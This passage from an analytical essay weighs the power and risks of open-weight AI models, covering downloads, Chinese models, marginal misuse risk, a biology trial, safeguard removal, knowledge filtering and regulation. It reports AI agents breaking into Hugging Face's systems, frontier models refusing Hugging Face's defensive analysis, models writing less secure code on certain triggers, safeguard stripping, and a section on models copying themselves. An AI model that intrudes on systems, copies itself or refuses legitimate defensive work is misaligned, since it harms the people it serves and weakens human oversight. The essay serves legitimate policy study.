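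Much of this change began with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download from 2022 onwards. Thousands of hobbyists trained small add-ons for it, for example to imitate an artistic style. This spread power over what the model draws, but the add-ons don't work without the underlying model. Similarly, the most popular developer in the year to August 2025 was a community that repackages other people's models to run on home computers. The index also began to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together accounted for 14 per cent of recent downloads. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technique spreads power, which then becomes concentrated among the leaders in the next technique.

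The figures on training data support the critics. Models whose developers made the training data available accounted for 79 per cent of downloads in 2022 and 39 per cent by 2025. Downloads are also a poor measure of economic power, since a hobbyist and a bank with a million customers may each download a model once.

### Why companies give models away

Economists call two products complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. Cheap petrol helps carmakers, and cheap models likewise help anyone who sells something people need in order to use a model. *AI is Oil, Not God*, from the business newsletter Not Boring, applies this to the companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights. Models run on Nvidia's chips and Dell's machines, Microsoft puts them into its products, and Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that use them or compete with them. The newsletter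 approves of the letter but calls signing it "a selfish act" that also happens to help consumers.

Nvidia has a further reason to want many companies to train and run models. Yoav Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that none of those companies may then be strong enough to develop its own chips. Nvidia could do very well by supplying them all, even if they struggle. Someone who wants to break up OpenAI's power by making models cheap should therefore expect part of that power to move to Nvidia.

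Sam Altman once proposed using a free model more aggressively, to hold back competitors. On 1 October 2022 he wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a language model soon that was about as capable as GPT-3 and could run on consumer hardware, before the company behind Stable Diffusion or somebody else did. He expected the release to discourage other companies from publishing equally strong models and to make it harder for new projects to find investors. The email came out in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage.

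A start-up that hopes to build a decent model has to tell investors why anyone would want it when OpenAI, a famous laboratory, offers a comparable one for free and still sells its stronger models. Advocates of personal AI would have what they ask for, a decent model on their own machines, but there might be fewer independent laboratories to build the next one.

The email is evidence of what Altman wanted, but not that the plan would have worked. OpenAI didn't publish another open language model until its gpt-oss family in 2025, and by then Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had released many. A selfish motive doesn't make a model worse for the person who downloads it, but it does affect how long a company keeps releasing models. A company that releases weights to hurt a rival, or to sell chips, has no reason to continue once the rival is gone or the chips sell without the free models.

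The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* objects that American open releases are voluntary, one-off events that developers can't plan around. AI companies want permission to cooperate on security without breaking competition law, and the think tank proposes granting it if they commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would make releases an obligation, but it would also relax the law against collusion, and someone who worries about concentrated power might reasonably think the trade isn't worth it.

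Artzi asks who pays to train open models. If Chinese laboratories have trained theirs on the answers of closed models, which some people doubt, then OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers have helped pay for that training. In that case, replacing the closed companies would probably deprive open models of one of their sources of support.

### Chinese models and two governments

Many of the best open models come from China. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese models had 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones. Chinese law requires their developers to cooperate with state intelligence work, and Beijing also regulates what models may output.

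Some of this influence remains after the download. The institute cites an American government evaluation in which DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did in English, even when the testers ran the downloaded weights. It also cites the security firm CrowdStrike, which found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned an unrelated subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs. Booz Allen, a consultancy to the American government, reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for that government.

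The Manhattan Institute wants more American releases, so it has a reason to stress these results. They don't show sabotage, because training a model to treat Tibet as a forbidden subject might make it behave strangely whenever Tibet comes up, without anybody intending it to write insecure code. The institute says there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a backdoor in a model. Still, an owner can retrain a model to fix only the flaws she notices, and she will notice a slanted answer about Taiwan much more easily than a careless password check in the model's code.

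A person who switches from an American hosted model to a Chinese open one exchanges one state's influence for another's, but the two work differently. Washington could make Anthropic cut off foreign customers in June because they were using the company's servers. Beijing can affect how a company trains a model and whether it publishes the next one, but it can't read what a Canadian journalist types into the copy on her laptop, or switch that copy off because of her nationality. For most private purposes, Beijing's influence is easier to live with because it ends once the model is downloaded.

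In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on Hugging Face's own servers. An American company's defence thus still depended on a Chinese company's decision to release its model openly, but someone who can choose between suppliers under rival governments is harder to coerce than someone with only one supplier.

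### Thirty thousand agents and a laptop

If everyone had the same weights, with no lag and no political bias, people would still differ enormously in how many copies they could run. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. A good laptop can run one agent, or perhaps a few, at a useful speed. A laptop running one agent would need about 82 years to match one day's work on that platform, even if it could run Anthropic's best model as fast as Anthropic does.

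How much the number of agents matters depends on the task. Someone who wants to translate a letter gains nothing from having 30,000 agents instead of one. A model on a tenant's laptop may also explain her lease about as well as her landlord's data centre could. But if the two go to court over a million pages of records, the landlord's agents can read them all in a morning, while her laptop would get through only a small fraction. More agents also help in finding software flaws, since each can examine a different part of the code, and in research, where a company can try thousands of ideas and keep the few that work. In politics, a party with enough agents could hold a separate conversation with every voter.

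Download records suggest that computing power is unequally distributed even among people who use open models. According to Longpre and colleagues, the average downloaded model grew from 827 million weights in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. A few users with powerful computers moved to much bigger models, while the typical user's computing power changed little.

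A company can also use its agents to improve its next model. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, though it isn't fully autonomous in any part of it. The research group METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Anthropic redacted much of the report because, according to co-founder Sam McCandlish, the reasons for the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might serve as a roadmap for others.

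His caution may well be right, but it also means that Anthropic could publish the weights of its best model and still keep secret how the company works so fast. People who downloaded the model would catch up for a few months, then fall behind again. Researchers on AI-enabled coups fear this sort of lead in the hands of a small group, and releasing one model would only shorten it.

No small group of AI companies owns all the world's computers, though. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May 2026 finding that the frontier laboratories did not yet use most AI computing power, along with a warning that Anthropic and OpenAI might grow rapidly. Someone with open weights and some money can rent the computers to run them. But Epoch AI also estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, renting chips will become more expensive, even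 when the weights are free.

### Prices and switching

Decentralists answer first that public weights lower prices. Any company with servers can sell the use of a model whose weights are public, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition between these hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The logic is sound, but prices can take time to fall. When Kimi K3 was released, most of the hosts that Willison found for it charged the same price as Moonshot. Competition also removes only the profit on the model. Hosts still have to pay for chips, so their prices include whatever Nvidia can charge for them.

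Cheap models also haven't won most of the market. Longpre and colleagues cite research which found that open models cost a sixth as much to deploy as closed ones, but that closed models had 80 per cent of usage and 95 per cent of revenue. Those shares imply that closed models earned nearly five times as much per unit of use. Customers may pay more because closed models are better or because switching is too much trouble, but the shares alone don't show which.

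The best evidence on switching comes from OpenRouter, where developers can choose among hundreds of models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens processed there, without seeing the text. Open models' share of the tokens grew to about a third by late 2025. Two DeepSeek models made up more than half of open-model use at the end of 2024, but a year later no model made up more than a quarter of it. New models gained a substantial share within weeks and kept it after the initial excitement. Aubakirova and colleagues conclude that developers face "low switching friction".

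They work for Andreessen Horowitz and OpenRouter, which sells a service for switching between models. Their sample is a bigger problem than their interests, because people who sign up for such a service are unusually likely to switch. Longpre and colleagues decided not to use OpenRouter's figures for a related reason, its limited range of users and models. Even on OpenRouter, closed models from outside China had about 70 per cent of the tokens over the year, and some early users of a model stayed with it far longer than people who arrived later. The data therefore shows that developers can move quickly between models when software makes it easy, but not that a hospital with three years of work invested in one supplier can do the same.

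An open model may not work the same way after a user changes hosts. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six open models at competing hosts in three rounds. Quality, speed, availability and price differed sharply between hosts of the same model. Hosts that charged more were consistently faster, but they did not reliably give better answers. One host's copy did almost normally on knowledge questions but failed catastrophically on problems that needed several steps of reasoning, so a customer who tried it with a few trivia questions would not have noticed the fault.

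He and colleagues found that a customer who tests the hosts first can save money without losing quality. Most of this gain in bargaining power goes to customers who can do the testing. A company with engineers can automate the tests, while a private user will probably stay with her current host or trust a service like OpenRouter to choose for her.

### Blocked countries and retired models

Some people can't buy access to a closed model at any price. *Open-Source Large Language Models and AI Health Equity* notes that leading companies block internet addresses from certain countries, where credit card payments may not work either. DeepSeek has published versions of its models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion weights, which anyone with the hardware can run. At 4 bits per weight, the smallest needs less than 1 GB of memory and the largest about 336 GB. A patient in a blocked country could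 therefore run a weak medical adviser on her phone, while a well-funded hospital there could run a much stronger one.

It is hard to find out how many people in censored countries actually use local models, because models that run offline send no usage data. OpenRouter's records don't help, because they locate customers by billing address and so leave out everyone who can't pay. Apple's removal of Maple from its Chinese app store at least shows that officials there thought a private chatbot worth suppressing. Some of the people they had in mind have probably downloaded a local model instead.

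Published weights also remain usable after their supplier retires the model. This matters to scientists because nobody can repeat an analysis that relied on a hosted model the company has retired. *Designing reproducible large-language-model-assisted scientific analyses* recommends considering open weights because others can retrieve and rerun them years later. It adds that an exact repeat may also need the same software, settings and hardware, and that closed models often perform better.

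### What a newspaper gains

A small newspaper could download GLM-5.2 to search leaked government files. If it runs the model on its own machine, the developer can't read the files, change the model during the investigation or cut the newspaper off when a minister complains. If it rents a server, it gives up some privacy but can change hosts when the price goes up. Suppliers and governments thus lose power to watch the newspaper, set its rules, withdraw the tool and charge whatever they like. The cypherpunks cared most about these kinds of power, and a newspaper that prints leaks has good reason to share their concern.

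But the newspaper has no say in whether Z.ai publishes a successor, and it can't see what the company trained the model on. The ministry under investigation can download the same model and run ten thousand copies over every phone record it holds. Many readers will hear the story from whatever assistant came with their phones, and the company that made the assistant decides how it summarises the story. Publishing more weights wouldn't change much of this.

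Competition law, limits on government surveillance and publicly owned computers would address those problems more directly. Stallman, who wants legislatures to restrain what people do to each other, could support all three. Timothy May would have found them harder to accept, because each relies on a state to restrain powerful institutions, including itself.

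## How much harm freely available models add

When someone runs GLM-5.2 on their own machine, the government can't get the model switched off, whether the user is a newspaper or a gang of fraudsters. How much this counts against publishing models depends on what the gang could have done without them.

### Counting only the difference

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to work out the marginal risk of releasing a model openly, meaning the harm the release adds. An analyst first names a specific threat and the people who would carry it out, then describes how much of this harm happens without open models and how society defends against it. Next, the analyst looks for evidence of what open models add and asks how easily new defences could reduce that added harm. Finally, the analyst states their assumptions.

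Suppose a gang cheats 100 people a month with scam emails it writes by hand and 130 with emails from an open model, and better spam filters then save 10 of those 130. The model has added 20 victims a month, even though it wrote every email. If the gang could have got equally good emails from a hosted chatbot by lying about what they were for, publishing the model's weights has added almost no harm. Kapoor and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work.

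They found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of these steps. They wrote that the six studies could still be right, but that none was enough by itself to show that open models increase the risk. Several of them worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But their method doesn't always favour open models, and they used it to conclude that open image generators do considerable harm.

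The method has limits, which they acknowledge. It doesn't weigh the harm against the benefits of a release, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The choice of baseline can also mislead. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the previous one did. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the attack is 2.6 times as likely to succeed. A developer deciding whether to publish one model and a legislature considering open models in general should therefore use different baselines.

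### Sexual abuse imagery

The best-documented added harm comes from image generators. People had made fake sexual pictures with Photoshop for years, and Kapoor and colleagues mention a Telegram bot that had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. Open image generators made this much easier, because someone with no artistic skill can adapt one to depict a particular person, and many run on a laptop or even a phone.

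The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. It found more AI-generated child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026). Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the totals as 6,310 for the half-year and just over 4,500 for 2025, so the monthly rate almost tripled. Those figures cover only still images. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that the number of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, and that 65 per cent of them were in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other criminal videos.

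These counts depend partly on where the analysts look and what the public reports to them, as the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains, so they don't cover everything that exists. The same page lists 15,036 AI-generated images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined, 8,029 of them from 2025. The annual total therefore rose by only about 15 per cent, and part of the jump in videos was probably a switch from stills. AI-generated material is still a small part of the problem. It appeared in 491 reports in 2025, while the foundation confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026).

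The foundation gives no figure for the share that offenders make with open models, but it calls open-source systems their "tool of choice". Its analysts have seen offenders on dark-web forums advise one another against hosted services, which might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 adapted models on one forum, including some that produce likenesses of known victims. The foundation says open video models released in 2025 "may also have contributed" to that year's rise in videos.

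The forum bans are good evidence because they show that offenders expect a hosted service to be riskier for them. But people who gather on anonymous forums care more about anonymity than most, so their habits may not be typical. Hosted systems have also caused the same kind of harm. X restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026 after an outcry over reports that people were using it to sexualise pictures of women and children.

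Open models have clearly made this harm worse, though nobody knows exactly how much. It also falls on people who had no say in it. Offenders have trained models on pictures of a woman whom the foundation calls Olivia. A man she trusted abused her from the age of three to eight. She is now in her twenties, and strangers can generate new images of her abuse. Hartford's principle that his computer should do what he wants is weakest in cases like this.

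Most advocates of personal models want language models, though, and a program that drafts email or translates letters adds little to this trade. Stopping future releases also wouldn't undo the damage, since the image generators are already on people's disks. Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping their spread was no longer feasible, but that a crackdown on models specially adapted for abuse was feasible and justified.

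### A virus-building trial with 153 novices

Critics fear biological weapons most, and the best evidence on that risk is a randomised trial. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Between June and August 2025, they spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, trying to learn skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked on a stand-in virus. Both groups got safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI models, but no teaching in laboratory techniques.

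A random 76 of the 153 participants could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each participant was in.

The main test was whether participants could complete three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter, and also with models more than doubling it.

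The range is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69 per cent of its members learned to grow cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The researchers also combined all the tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had not planned this analysis before the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

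The participants' accounts help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because they needed to see how somebody handles cells. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals, mistakes that a beginner can't easily recognise. A trained biologist could, and might therefore gain more from a model than these students did.

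The trial tested only closed models, so it didn't compare them with open ones. Its results are still relevant to open models, which on general tests would have caught up with mid-2025 closed models around the beginning of 2026. Some of the tested models had also worried their makers. Anthropic had put stricter protections around Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Participants used models from the Opus 4 series without the classifiers and got modest help at most.

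A real attacker would have a harder time in some ways, because Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials. But he could take longer than eight weeks, use a newer model and ask it questions at home. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and note that novices may become better at getting useful answers out of models.

### Scams, explosives and hacking

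In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the search for flaws in software. Hackers had long had automatic tools for finding them, and defenders could run the same models on their own code. The paper found no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models for this. But the judgement depended on the assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By May 2026, according to Michigan Public, the most advanced closed models were becoming good at both spotting flaws and writing code to exploit them, so the 2024 judgement needs checking again.

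The public evidence of criminals using open models is thin. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where one member wanted to bypass an AI model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another recommended a program that removes refusals. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. Neither case shows that a model made an attack possible, since the first is only advice and the second may be a boast. Members of Congress also watched a demonstration of altered models in April 2026, and one of them spoke afterwards about weapons of mass destruction. Such a demonstration can show that a model will answer a question, but not that the answer is correct or that the information wasn't already available in a library.

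More is known about the misuse of closed models. Michigan Public reports that people have used mainstream chatbots to plan mass violence, and OpenAI has published accounts of attackers using language models to write deceptive emails and hacking code. OpenAI's own agents carried out the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says it is misguided to see open models as inherently dangerous, but it gives no figures on harm and wrongly names Claude as the model that attacked Hugging Face.

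Comparing lists of known cases is biased against closed models. A company that hosts a model can see what its customers ask for and publish what it finds, but no one keeps records of what people ask a model on a laptop, so the lists will miss some criminals who used open models. The lack of documented cases is better evidence about very large attacks, which people would notice whatever tool the attackers used.

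### Models that copy themselves

The British government's AI Security Institute has tested models on some of the separate skills they would need to copy themselves to new computers, but cautions that doing well in these tests doesn't mean a model could copy itself under real conditions.

One reason is that a model would have to complete many steps in a row. If copying itself took six steps and it succeeded at each one 80 per cent of the time, it would complete all six only about 26 per cent of the time. Outside a test, it would also have to avoid attracting attention from the owners of the computers it was using. But a model that can try again after a failure would succeed more often.

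Publishing a model's weights makes one of the steps easy, because the model doesn't have to steal them. How much risk this adds depends on how hard the remaining steps are, and researchers have hardly begun to measure it. Kapoor and colleagues left out AI takeover scenarios, which they called speculative. OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss for dangerous skills in 2025 but left out self-improvement because the model was nowhere near a worrying level. Most published estimates of marginal risk are thus about deliberate misuse by people.

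### Testing the worst version before release

An AI security executive told Michigan Public that anyone with an internet connection and a laptop costing about $400 can now permanently remove the safeguards from an open model. Seger and colleagues wanted risk assessments to account for such changes.

Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to create the most dangerous version of the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to stop refusing requests, and then to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. OpenAI assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of millions of dollars. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. The retrained model did better than human experts on these questions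 but worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions.

They then compared the retrained model with models people could already use. It did worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. A model reaches High in biology when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss was slightly better than the open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba on some biology tests and about equal on others. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or hacking, and OpenAI then published gpt-oss.

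OpenAI was assessing its own product, but one flaw in the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the competing models in the same way, and those models would probably have scored higher if retrained. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3. Participants in Hong's trial had access to o3, so the trial's modest result applies reasonably well to gpt-oss too.

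That result may not hold for long, however. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Open models usually catch up with closed ones within months, so the next few open releases could easily reach the High level that gpt-oss did not.

Testing of this kind is still the most direct way for a developer to learn what capabilities it would be giving away. But imitating an attacker who can spend millions of dollars is expensive, which supports Masnick's worry that only the largest companies could afford to comply with mandatory tests.

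### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead keep a model from learning the most dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon, then trained several models from scratch. A program searched the training text for words from a list. In the strictest version, it discarded every document with at least two of them, 8 to 9 per cent of the total. In another version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

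The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than unfiltered ones but did as well on general tests. O'Brien and colleagues then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing biology, over 10,000 rounds of adjustment. Filtering still substantially limited how much the models learned. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within a few hundred rounds of such adjustment.

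OpenAI had less success with a milder version of the idea. It filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well at biology as a similar OpenAI model whose data had not been halved. This is compatible with the result of O'Brien and colleagues, because a model may learn most of a subject from half the text. Their models also have only 6.9 billion weights, a fifth as many as the model on Buterin's laptop, and a much stronger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

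The resistance also has practical limits. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the models on about 1,800 times as much text as the 300 million tokens, so a well-funded attacker could continue retraining for much longer. Someone with less money could give the model the missing documents or let it search for them. The filtered models could use dangerous information when it was included in the prompt, and no defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with such documents. Filtering therefore helps most against a novice who doesn't know which documents he needs. It also makes a model less useful to an honest virologist, though she can supply the papers herself.

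Filtering seems harder to apply to hacking, because a model that never learned how programs fail would be poor at repairing them, and defenders want open models for repairs. An image generator that never learned what sexual activity looks like would be safer, but offenders already train their own additions on real abuse images and could restore that knowledge.

### What past results say about stronger models

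Studies that found little added harm in 2024 or 2025 are reassuring about the models of those years. How far their findings apply to later models depends on why the harm was small.

Much of the difficulty in Hong's trial was physical. Participants had to keep cells alive for weeks and carry out unfamiliar procedures by hand, which a better chatbot would not do for them. Better advice would still help, as would a model that stopped recommending the wrong DNA. Abuse imagery has no physical stage, because the generator produces the finished picture. That may be why the forecasters in the biology study expected too much, while the Internet Watch Foundation, which warned in 2024 that AI imagery would escalate quickly, saw videos multiply the following year. Hacking is also done entirely on computers, so a better model is likely to make a difference there sooner than in a laboratory. The disappointing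 result with cells and viruses is therefore not good evidence that the risk from hacking is low.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence too. If the chance of one were 10 per cent a year, there would still be a 73 per cent chance of three years passing without one. Three such years are evidence against the view that disaster was nearly certain, but they are too few to tell us whether the risk is small or one that most people would find intolerable.

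Trials with newer models would help most, but they take a long time. The biology trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. By then, open models had probably reached the general capability of the models used in the trial. Researchers who want to warn developers before an open model reaches a dangerous level will have to test closed models as soon as they appear and publish their results sooner.

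### What defenders can do with a delay

Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months, and Scott Alexander expects this gap to help defenders. Security researchers told Michigan Public that companies using closed models to find and fix flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open ones.

A few months can be enough to find and fix a flaw, but the fix protects only those who install it. A large software company may do that in a day, while a small hospital may keep an old machine running for years because replacing it would interrupt treatment. The hospital is still exposed when an open model that can find the same flaw comes out. Defenders also need to be able to use the closed model without its safeguards refusing their requests, as happened to Hugging Face's staff when they were investigating the July attack.

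A delay of a few months is far too short to develop and distribute a new vaccine, though it might be enough for a company that makes DNA to improve its checks on customers. With abuse imagery, defenders have no flaw to fix during the delay. The Internet Watch Foundation expects offenders who use open tools to benefit from advances that first appear in closed models, so the delay mostly postpones their ability to make better images.

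The delay could still give developers of open models some warning about misuse. The company that hosts a new model is the first to see how people misuse it, and it could tell those developers what to test for or leave out of their training data. But it has little commercial reason to help its competitors. The delay is also just the time other developers need to catch up, not a planned safety measure, and a company at the frontier could quickly end it by publishing its best model.

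## Whether governments can restrict open models

Advocates of uncontrolled models often say that a government can't ban a model once a company has published its weights, because anyone can copy them. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, has replied that a state can still stop companies from hosting or using the model, even if private copies survive. Whether such restrictions would be enough depends on what the state is trying to prevent.

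### Six points of control

A model passes through several hands before it reaches somebody's laptop, and a government could intervene at each stage.

| Point of control | What enforcement would need | Whom it would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export licences, customs checks and inspections against smuggling | Chipmakers and the owners of large data centres |
| Training | Records of who runs very large training jobs | The few companies that can afford such jobs |
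| Release | Tests before publication, and penalties for skipping them | Developers at home, but not those abroad |
| Hosting | Takedown orders, and a way to recognise altered copies | Sites that share weights and companies that rent out models |
| Business use | Disclosure rules, audits and reports from employees | Companies, especially large ones |
| Private possession | Searches of people's computers | Anyone who owns a computer |

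A government has to watch more people the later it intervenes. Early controls on developers and factories intrude on far fewer people, but a state can apply them only to those within its reach.

If the United States banned GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, it could order Hugging Face, an American company, to delete the files. It could also forbid other American companies from renting the model out or building products on it, so anyone who used GLM-5.2 through an American app would lose it. But it couldn't make Z.ai take the model back, and anyone who had saved a copy, whether a newspaper or a gang of fraudsters, would still have it.

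Mollick is therefore right that such a ban could have a large effect. It might work well to stop American businesses from depending on Chinese suppliers, because businesses have lawyers and auditors who check compliance, and disgruntled employees who may report violations. It would do much less to prevent an attack that requires only one copy of a model.

The people who ignored the ban would hardly be a random sample of owners, so the risk of misuse might fall less than the drop in ownership suggests. If the ban cut the number of owners from a million to ten thousand, and each still had a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the model, the chance of at least one misuse would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. But if everyone who was planning an attack kept a copy, the ban would stop only those who got the idea later or who needed a company to run the model for them. The Next Web makes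 a similar point about the June order against Anthropic's models, saying that a restriction takes a capability away from "the people who follow the rules".

Over time, a ban on business use could also discourage companies from publishing new models, since they publish them partly to win customers. The surviving copies would then fall further behind. One country's ban might not have this effect, though, because Z.ai could still look for customers in other countries.

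### Chips and training

A law about powerful models needs a way to identify them before anyone has tested them. Most proposals use the number of arithmetic operations performed in training. A developer can estimate this number in advance, and an inspector can check it against how many chips were used and how long they ran.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 partially exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and guidance for businesses that build on the model. Developers who publish the weights under a free and open-source licence, and describe the model's architecture and use, don't have to do either. They must still have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

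The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, which it presumes once training has used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The Act doesn't forbid publishing the weights. Its duties for users of AI don't apply to purely personal use, such as Buterin's use of a model on his laptop.

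Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5's training compute was a little over half the Act's threshold. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights. By the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token, it would have crossed the threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than about 16 trillion tokens. The largest open models are therefore near the point where the exemption ends, but Covenant-72B, the largest model in the earlier table of decentralised training runs, used only about a twentieth of the threshold compute.

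California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024, set its threshold ten times higher and covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Because developers can't shut down copies held by other people, the final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The duty of care still extended to versions that others had cheaply modified, which would have worried any company thinking of publishing its weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought a smaller, specialised model might be as dangerous as a large one.

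His objection is serious for open models, because a little fine-tuning can give a model a dangerous skill while leaving it far below the threshold. A lower threshold would cover more such models but also burden the volunteers and small companies that Artem X and Howard worry about.

Just Security argues that controls on chips may buy time but are unlikely to succeed when people around the world can adapt published models. The controls may even encourage the publication of open models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think a shortage of computing power leaves China about two years behind the United States, and it describes Beijing's support for open weights as partly a response to that shortage. Smuggling also weakens the controls. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026)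 describes a push in Congress for stricter chip controls after allegations that a large Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped to supply China.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which provoked Artem X, is the most detailed recent proposal from an AI company. Amodei writes that he had mixed feelings about SB 1047 because legislators in 2024 didn't yet know which risks to write rules for. He had seen the same difficulty with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. Given a fixed list of requirements, he writes, a company may well spend 95 per cent of its effort on requirements that turn out to matter very little. He therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests.

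By June 2026 he thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules, citing the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, as an example. A qualified outside tester would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It would check for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

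The essay doesn't mention open-weight models, and its rules fit them badly. A government can block the release of an open model but can't undo it, so testers would have to find any faults beforehand. Amodei also wants developers of advanced models to protect their weights with strong security. Taken literally, that would ban publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. He probably doesn't intend this, because his July statement called for the same tests for open and closed models, which would be pointless if no open model could pass. But a law would have to distinguish publishing weights from failing to protect them.

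Artem X fears that a licensing power will grow once it exists. Amodei tries to guard against this by limiting the government's power to the four dangers and asking for protection against political favouritism. But he also says the strongest systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft and require harsher measures. Someone who distrusts governments could reasonably take this as a sign that the limits are temporary.

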